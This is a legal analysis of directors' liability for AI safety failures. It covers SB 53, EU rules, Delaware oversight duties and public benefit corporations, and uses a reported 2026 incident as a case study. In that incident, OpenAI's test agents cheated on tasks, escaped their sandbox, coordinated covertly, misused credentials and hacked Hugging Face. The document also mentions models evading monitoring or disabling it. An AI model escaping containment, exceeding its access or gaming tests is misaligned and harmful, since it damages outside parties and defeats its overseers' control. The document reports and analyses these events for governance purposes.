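None of these instruments penalizes directors personally for their company's safety failures. SB 53's civil penalty applies to the "large frontier developer", and the European fines apply to the provider. Davis Polk describes New York's enforcement powers as powers against developers, and the Illinois penalties also apply to developers. New York's department has yet to write its rules, so its approach to named executives could change, but the act is currently aimed at the company.

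A shareholder could bring a derivative suit to recover a penalty from directors who caused it in bad faith, but few lawyers would take a case with only $1 million at stake. The statutes matter more to directors when a violation accompanies a much larger loss.

### How a statute turns a safety risk into a compliance duty

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having outside specialists test each new model's hacking ability before employees use it widely. The head of research skips the test to save three weeks. The model then breaks into a supplier's network, and the developer pays $2 billion to settle the supplier's claims.

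Before SB 53, a shareholder suing the directors over a skipped test would have faced the same obstacle as the shareholders of SolarWinds. No law required the test, so the amount of testing was a business judgment. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so skipping a test promised in that framework now violates the act. The shareholder can therefore argue that the directors failed to oversee compliance with the law.

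The outcome would depend on what the directors knew. If they knowingly approved the violation to gain three weeks, they acted disloyally, even if the early launch looked profitable. If they learned from an employee's anonymous report that staff were skipping tests and deliberately did nothing, the shareholder would have an ignored-warning claim. If they had never set up a way to learn whether the company was following its framework, the shareholder would have a missing-system claim. If they had a working reporting system and nobody told them about the skipped test, the suit would probably fail, as the one against AmSouth's directors did.

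In the first three cases, the shareholder could seek the $2 billion if the violation caused the loss. The state's $1 million penalty does not limit what directors may owe their company.

SB 53's quarterly reports make it easier to prove that directors ignored a warning. Directors usually defend themselves by saying that a warning never reached them, but the act requires the company to deliver one kind of warning to them. If the reports are part of the directors' meeting materials, a shareholder may also be able to obtain them under Delaware's inspection law. A company that fails to pass the reports on breaks the law, but its directors could more easily argue that they did not know.

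The change could also matter for SpaceX's directors. Texas allows directors to be held liable on only a few grounds, one of which is a knowing violation of law, and safety statutes add to the laws they might knowingly violate. The 3% shareholding requirement would still stop most investors from suing.

The argument fits Delaware's existing cases, but no Delaware court appears to have applied it to an AI safety statute. Congress could also weaken the argument, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state acts with a weaker law, some safety failures that violate those acts would again be only business risks.

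### A company that follows its own weak framework

A developer can avoid much of this exposure by promising less. Suppose the same company's framework had said only that it "considers" outside testing "where appropriate", and the head of research considered a test, decided against it and recorded the decision. The company would have followed its framework even if the model then broke into the same network and caused the same loss.

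California's attorney general would have a hard case against the company in this example, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum level of risk. A framework that left out outside testing might violate the act, but one that described it vaguely probably would not. An Illinois audit would not necessarily help either, since the company did everything its framework promised. The auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own framework, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, which was writing before the governor signed the bill.

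The shareholder would therefore be in the same position as the SolarWinds shareholders. An employee might have used the anonymous channel, which covers serious dangers as well as violations, to warn that the framework was dangerously weak. That warning would reach the directors, but without a breach of law their response would normally be a business judgment. The company could even weaken a strict framework shortly before a launch, because SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

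The rule therefore gives lawyers a reason to advise vague commitments. A developer that promises ten specific tests can break the law in more ways than a competitor that makes vaguer promises. Some pressures discourage vagueness. Customers and investors can read and compare the frameworks, and a company that describes a weak process as rigorous may be making a false statement.

European law is the strongest of these pressures, because the AI Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risk regardless of what its own documents promise. Signatories to the code of practice also commit to set criteria for acceptable risk and not to proceed with a model that fails them. Each company writes its own criteria, but the Commission can find them inadequate. A shareholder could then argue in a Delaware court that directors who knew their framework fell short had knowingly let the company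 break European law.

### Do these laws reward paperwork?

Critics can cite the weak framework as evidence that these laws reward companies for producing documents. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law based on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The legislature partly conceded this in the act, which says that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

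Delaware law adds to the problem because a board can use the same documents to defend itself. Directors who meet regularly about a weak framework and keep careful minutes would have much of the evidence that protected Boeing's directors in the second case.

Supporters reply that audits and incident reports show whether the company does what its documents say. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor can ask for the results of a test that the company promised in its framework and discover that nobody ran it. The auditor's report would then give directors a specific warning of a legal violation, which is much harder to dismiss than a general concern about safety culture.

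This works well against false paperwork but poorly against weak paperwork, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework has no standard by which to fail the framework itself. It can also be hard to keep the auditor independent. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Such help may be unavoidable when an investigation needs a frontier model to read the evidence, but it would raise doubts under AB 1405's rule against interests that impair an auditor's objectivity.

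Incident reporting is the stronger part of the reply, because the law defines what counts as an incident rather than leaving it to the company. However, California's definition is narrow. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $200 million of another firm's data without injuring anyone, the developer would usually not have to report it. The main exception is if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The European code covers more kinds of incident, and gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious damage to property.

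California also exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. A shareholder who wants to know whether the directors responded to an incident will still have to check the board's minutes.

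## The oversight duty applied to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI later published a detailed account of the attack and the warning signs its staff had seen. The incident is probably the best-documented safety failure at a frontier AI developer, although most of the evidence concerns engineers and security staff rather than directors.

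### What happened and what staff noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to seal the agents off from outside systems, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face because it hosted material related to the tests. An experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release drove most of the activity.

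*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

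| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other in a shared software service, then reached the internet despite restrictions; some used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face | Around 26 May, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
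| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service and blocked known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it; OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
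| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led staff to connect the agents to Hugging Face the next day; OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

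OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem but had not connected them. On 27 June, responders recognised that agents were using a shared service as a message board. Eight days later, by OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the next incident did not know the message board existed. They approved repairs to the software, and agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, issued the same day, uses the milder "could have". OpenAI also had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

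This account comes largely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which set the dates they could study and could redact non-public information from their report. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it does not cover what managers told the board.

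### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the experimental model. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. In September its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

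OpenAI also gave its responders stricter rules. After an alert of the most severe kind, they should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first case by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the operating company OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. The state has named no directors or officers, but it could use the placeholders to add them.

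Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, although it had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. He argues that this conduct broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these allegations.

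California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, more than 50 had not been made public. Some may have been minor, since the 80 are cases that OpenAI itself reported rather than confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

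The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

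California also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate and the alert was among the most severe, responders exceeded the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced less than a month earlier.

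The state wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

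### Other investigations and lawsuits

Several other authorities and groups have acted against OpenAI. Some of their cases began before the attack or concern ChatGPT's effects on users, but they overlap with the dispute over how OpenAI develops its models.

| Who acted | Whom they named | What they seek | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general, 1 June | Five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman | Damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and, since September, a ban on developing new models without outside oversight | Lawsuit pending; judge had not decided on the ban by mid-November |
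| Alabama's attorney general, 24 August | OpenAI, with Altman named in the announcement | Answers, under subpoena, about safeguards and possible breaches of consumer protection law | Investigation |
| Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley, 9 September | OpenAI, in a letter to Altman | Answers to 16 questions and internal records by 1 October | Inquiry; no findings appear to be public |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, 29 September | OpenAI | An order to stop its agents entering other people's systems without permission | Lawsuit filed; no reported ruling |
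| Eight states, October | OpenAI | Penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they follow human values | Lawsuits filed in several courts; no reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | A ban on further development of the most advanced models | Lawsuit filed; no reported ruling |

Florida's case is unusual because it names an individual. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state sued Altman personally for alleged harms from ChatGPT, under theories including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The case began before the Hugging Face attack and does not depend on it.

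Before Alabama opened its investigation, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman in early August telling OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a coalition including Alabama told the company to stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show that it had control. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Steve Marshall accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" but did not identify any failure by its board.

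The four nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative) rely partly on the developers' own statements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports their claim that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. LASST's case is narrower and concerns unauthorised access to computers. OpenAI called LASST's case meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

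No shareholder appears to have sued OpenAI's directors over the incident. OpenAI is still private, and many of its shareholders are employees or business partners with reasons to avoid a public dispute. Investors who first buy shares after a future stock market listing could not bring a derivative suit over the incident, because Delaware law generally requires plaintiffs in such suits to have owned shares at the time of the wrong.

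### Did the board have a reporting system?

A claim that OpenAI's directors failed to set up an oversight system looks weak. The company's monitoring tools raised alerts, and staff investigated them. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and their safeguards, and the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety. Blue Bell's board had nothing comparable for food safety.

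A shareholder would have to argue that these arrangements left out the risk that mattered. A committee that reviewed models before release but never asked about models in internal tests would have a gap like the one at Blue Bell. OpenAI's repairs give this argument some support. In August, the company was still adding a procedure to escalate signs that a model was acting against its developer's intentions, and still clarifying who had the authority to stop a test.

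A judge would probably see these as flaws in a working system, as at AmSouth, and flaws alone do not show bad faith. The judge would also have to decide which board's system to examine. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but a shareholder of the operating company would be suing that company's directors and would need to show what information reached them.

### Did the directors ignore a warning?

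There is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff failed to act on warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the company's technical report. LASST goes further, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Atkins' *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026).

In a lawsuit against a company, a court can often treat what employees knew as the company's knowledge. An oversight claim depends instead on what each director knew, so the advice that on-call staff gave on 27 June is not evidence against a director who never heard about it.

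The shareholder would also need to connect the warning to a violation of law, which the SolarWinds shareholders could not do. OpenAI's shareholders would have a better argument because OpenAI's own agents attacked another company, whereas SolarWinds was attacked by outside criminals. Laws against unauthorised access might therefore apply to OpenAI itself. LASST relies on a California law against intentional access without permission, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. It is unclear whether a company acts intentionally when its agents enter a system that nobody told them to enter. Shareholders might also have an argument under SB 53 if OpenAI did not apply controls that it promised in its safety framework.

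### Three versions of what the board knew

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack mentions an internal team, on-call staff and incident leaders, but no director. This is only weak evidence that the board did not know, since a technical report would not usually describe board meetings. The best evidence would be the minutes and papers of both boards and the safety committee from late May to 20 July. They would show whether anyone told directors about the May sighting, the June alert or the July compromise, and whether a director had any part in restarting the tests on 7 July.

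SB 53 requires companies to share employee reports with directors every quarter, and those reports could be just as important. If a member of the team that noticed the agents in May had filed one, the directors should have received the warning. State investigators can also demand emails, which shareholders can seldom inspect, so California's case may uncover evidence that a shareholder could later use.

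If nobody told the board before 20 July, the ignored-warning claim would fail, and the missing-system claim would succeed only if the records showed that the board made no real effort to learn about the safety of internal testing. If the response staff simply didn't pass the information on, probably nobody would be liable, though an officer who deliberately hid it could be.

The directors would also be safe from liability if they were told of the problem and acted on it. For example, managers might have told the safety committee on 6 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and presented a plan to remove the exposed credentials and rebuild the service. If the committee questioned the plan and accepted it in good faith, its position would resemble that of Boeing's directors in the second case, even if the plan failed within days.

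The answer is less certain if the board was warned but took no action and let testing continue. If directors heard only that agents had overloaded a piece of internal software, allowing more tests was a business judgment, even if a poor one. But if they knew that agents had already used strangers' credentials on an outside platform, understood that this was probably illegal, and chose to avoid a delay by continuing the tests without new controls, the case would come close to the claim against Massey Energy's directors, who allegedly let managers break safety law for the sake of production. OpenAI has not said whether anyone at the company knew at the time that agents had used those credentials.

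In his letter, Hawley called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless", according to CNA. Even if that criticism is accurate, an exculpation clause would protect directors from paying damages, because Delaware courts treat recklessness of this kind as gross negligence.

Once OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack and publicly described the incident as a "warning shot", its board could hardly claim later that it did not know agents could escape from tests. The pauses and new controls are evidence that the company responded. The alleged failure of 20 September would help a shareholder mainly if the directors learned that the new controls were not working and then did nothing.

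### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places they should not have, according to KPBS. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. Press accounts of the lawsuits describe no comparable break-in at Google, although the nonprofits have sued it too. These incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem affects the whole industry, but they would not excuse directors who ignored a warning about their own company. They also give every other board notice of the risk. A general warning from a competitor's accident is weaker evidence of bad faith than a report from a company's own testers, so a suit at Anthropic or Meta would depend on the same kind of board records as one at OpenAI. Shareholders of Google's parent and Meta would also have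 difficulty showing that AI containment is central to companies that earn most of their money from advertising.

### Why the victims would not be paid

If a shareholder of OpenAI overcame all these obstacles and won $200 million from the directors, the money would go to OpenAI, because the damages measure what the directors' disloyalty cost the company. Hugging Face would receive none of it, and the shareholder would benefit only through the value of their shares.

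Hugging Face could sue OpenAI directly over the break-in but has chosen not to. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, Playtech reports. He had earlier said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public lawsuits would not compensate Hugging Face, because civil penalties would go to public authorities and LASST, which was not a victim itself, is seeking only a court order.

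A derivative suit could follow compensation to Hugging Face but could not substitute for it. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face the $100 million, the payment would be part of OpenAI's loss, and a shareholder could try to recover it from directors who had acted in bad faith. Hugging Face would keep the money, and the suit would determine whether OpenAI or its directors ultimately bore the cost.

If OpenAI paid Hugging Face nothing, the harm to Hugging Face would not count towards the damages the directors owe. Directors may therefore owe less when victims are too small or too busy to sue. Government penalties might not make up the difference. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, California's penalties against the two named defendants would total only $400,000. A court could count many more violations if it treated each misleading statement separately. OpenAI's larger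 losses may come from pausing training, which it said caused significant costs and delays. A shareholder could seek those losses too, but would have to prove that the directors' bad faith caused them.

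## What public benefit status adds to directors' duties

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people the company affects. That duty gives Hugging Face no claim against them over the break-in.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 to address the harm that businesses do to others, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a subchapter of the state's General Corporation Law, which had eight short sections in August 2026. The rest of that law still applies to these companies unless the subchapter provides otherwise.

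### Three interests to balance

Section 362 defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. The company's charter must name at least one specific benefit. A benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders.

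The stated purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI exclude very little. They are broad enough that directors can defend most decisions about an AI model as good for humanity eventually. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The eyewear company Warby Parker makes a narrower promise, to improve access to vision care.

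Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stated benefit, shareholders' financial interests, and the best interests of people the company materially affects. It doesn't rank the three or assign them weights.

### How the law protects directors

Under Section 365(b), directors do not owe a person a duty just because that person stands to gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Members of the public therefore cannot enforce the balancing requirement.

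The same provision protects directors against claims by shareholders. A director who makes a decision involving the balance meets her duties if she is informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The first written ruling on these duties came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was about to breach a loan condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders offered new money on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and accepted the deal. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the committee had not searched thoroughly enough.

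Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because it conflicts with the balance they must strike. He left open whether judges should still check that the balance was reasonable when control of such a company is sold. The suit failed regardless under section 365(b), because the shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and that they had no facts showing gross negligence.

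Cook read the "sound judgment" test as a ban on waste, which in Delaware means a deal that brings the company essentially nothing in return. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that section 365(b) works as a statutory business judgment rule. They advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests.

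The main difference from the ordinary rule is what directors need to know. Cook reasoned that they must inform themselves about all three interests, so a board that saw revenue forecasts but no safety tests would be easier to challenge, though it is unclear how much easier. The MPower shareholders failed partly because they alleged ignorance about only one interest, their own money. Directors accused of ignoring safety could argue that the complaint was just as incomplete, although safety arguably covers both the people affected and the public benefit.

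Even directors who did not try to balance the required interests would rarely pay damages. Under section 365(c), unless there is a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or indemnification, in which the company covers a director's legal costs. A company can choose a stricter rule in its charter. Without one, a shareholder is more likely to obtain a court order than damages.

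Public benefit status should not block an oversight claim against directors who knowingly let the company break the law, because that claim does not depend on how they balance competing interests. No Delaware court has yet decided the point.

### The report to shareholders

Section 366 requires the company to report to its shareholders at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

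The board chooses both the public benefit objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. A developer could choose to count the hospitals using its products rather than the times its models escaped from tests, and so report steady progress in a year when its models escaped repeatedly. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

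The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the charter or bylaws can require both.

### Who can sue

Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

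The $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million, since 2% of $100 million is $2 million. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, a tiny holding in a company whose base offering alone was 980 million shares. Financial Express lists chief executive Dario Amodei with about 245 million shares, roughly 10,000 times the minimum.

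The number of shares a plaintiff needs depends on the share price, because the law uses the shares' market value on the day the suit begins. Mint reported that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within days of the offering. At $75 a share, a plaintiff would need about 26,700 shares.

OpenAI is still private, so a plaintiff would need 2% of its shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $17 billion, roughly 8,500 times the threshold for a listed company. Most employees and small investors could not reach it even by combining their shares. Listing on a stock exchange therefore makes the public benefit duty far easier to enforce, although it also brings in shareholders who want profits.

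The threshold for suing is the same whether a shareholder thinks the board did too much for the public or too little, but investors who have lost money have a stronger reason to sue. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* were investors worried about the size of their stake, and no student borrower could have brought the case.

### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose a listed public benefit corporation has finished a model that it expects to earn $5 billion in six months. Its testers find that the model sometimes disables its own monitoring. The directors read the test results and the sales forecast, discuss what competitors are likely to do, and delay the release for six months. A competitor takes the customers, and a shareholder sues.

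The directors would probably win before trial. They were informed, they gained nothing personally, and the company got a safer product in return for the lost sales. Owning shares in the company would not normally give them a conflict of interest.

Directors of an ordinary corporation would probably win too, but they would have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. The board of a public benefit corporation can admit that shareholders may never recover the money lost to the delay.

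OpenAI's charter goes further by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues, CNA reports. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its latest model on 28 September 2026 over security concerns, and a shareholder would have little chance of showing that the board should have put sales first.

### Releasing a risky model

Now suppose the directors read the same reports and release the model immediately. They believe that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead, and that their company needs the revenue and influence to make the whole industry safer.

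Anthropic's founders have held a similar view. They believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

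Section 365(b) would probably also protect directors who considered the danger to outsiders and concluded that staying ahead would do more good than waiting. A judge could hardly find that no sensible person would agree with them, because some of the people building these systems do. Nobody can test their conclusion in advance either, because it depends on what competitors would do if the company waited.

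The directors would still be in breach if they ignored the test results, stood to gain personally from the launch or knew that it was illegal. The same limits apply at ordinary corporations, so public benefit status adds little restraint. Cook noted that when section 365(b) protects the directors, it also defeats claims that outsiders helped them breach their duties, so a partner that had pressed for the launch would be safe from such a claim.

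OpenAI's directors might have slightly less freedom. They could base the same argument about competitors on the mission, but minutes showing that they accepted a danger for the sake of revenue would contradict the charter. It is also uncertain how section 365(b) applies to them, because it protects decisions that involve the balancing of interests, and OpenAI's charter removes shareholders from that balance on safety issues.

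### Does the status restrain directors or only free them?

Critics can argue that public benefit status lets directors protect the public without making them accountable if they don't. The people the law is meant to benefit cannot sue, and the investors who can sue may not want directors to protect the public. The board sets the standards for its own report. The statute doesn't require a special vote to give up the status, so a company can drop it through an ordinary charter amendment unless its charter makes this harder.

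Lawyers who advise these companies describe similar freedom but regard it as an advantage. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, write that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm is one of those that advised Anthropic on its stock market offering.

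Defenders reply that the status removes a legal excuse for putting profit first. *Amoral Drift* describes Hart and Zingales's argument that boards drop their social commitments partly because they wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. Directors of a public benefit corporation cannot reasonably believe this, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests.

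The argument that public benefit status matters is strongest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the platform. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could lawfully refuse a similar offer from a careless buyer, and if they accepted, they could not claim that the law had forced them to.

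The reply is weaker for decisions about releasing models, because directors of ordinary companies could already delay a release. Public benefit status lets directors be more candid about their reasons, but it does not make them choose safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

So far the critics have the stronger argument on release decisions. A company that wanted to restrain its directors further could do so under existing law. Its charter could treat a failure to balance the required interests as a breach of loyalty, and could require the company to publish its public benefit report every year and have an outsider check it against an independent standard. Members of the public still couldn't sue, but shareholders would have better evidence and a claim for damages that exculpation would not block.

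## Bodies that appoint and remove the board at OpenAI and Anthropic

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders normally decide whether those directors keep their seats. In a 2023 explanation of its governance, Anthropic argued that directors have good reason to favour shareholders, even when the law lets them do otherwise, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. To change this, Anthropic and OpenAI each use an appointing body, which is a foundation or trust that can elect and remove directors for the sake of the company's mission.

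An appointing body makes directors answerable to someone other than investors, but that body also needs supervision. Two state attorneys general supervise OpenAI's appointing body, while the main check on Anthropic's comes from the company's own founders and employees.

### OpenAI's board against its investors and staff

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary and chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. The directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

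Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. They had the legal power to do so, and no court overturned their decision. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, which made the employees' threat to resign credible. Time reports that the employees also held valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value.

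The directors could have kept their seats, but they would have governed a company with hardly any staff. They gave way, and only Adam D'Angelo of the four stayed on the board.

The directors weakened their own position. They told employees that Altman had not been candid but gave no examples, and they appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, then signed the employees' letter opposing his own decision. A board with a specific complaint and a successor ready might have kept some employees' support. The crisis is therefore good evidence that an appointing body needs support inside the company, but weaker evidence that it must always lose to investors.

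### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

OpenAI later planned to remove all of the nonprofit's oversight powers, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. It needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it has its headquarters. State attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose, so they had a strong bargaining position.

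In October 2025, after nearly a year of negotiations, OpenAI turned its operating company into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Under the negotiated terms, the Foundation can replace the company's directors, and decisions on safety and security must consider only the mission. The terms also add two independent members, one a safety expert, to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The two attorneys general's offices monitor the company every quarter.

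The committee can veto decisions that affect safety, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The attorneys general also hired an outside organisation to check that enough of OpenAI's assets would go to the Foundation. Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if she had to, and that she expected the committee's safety expert to report any problem immediately.

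The Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI's board than most parent companies' shareholders have over theirs, but it has little independence from that board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, points out that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If the company's directors mishandled a warning about a model, the people entitled to dismiss them would mostly be those same directors. Fried also claims that Altman chose the current board.

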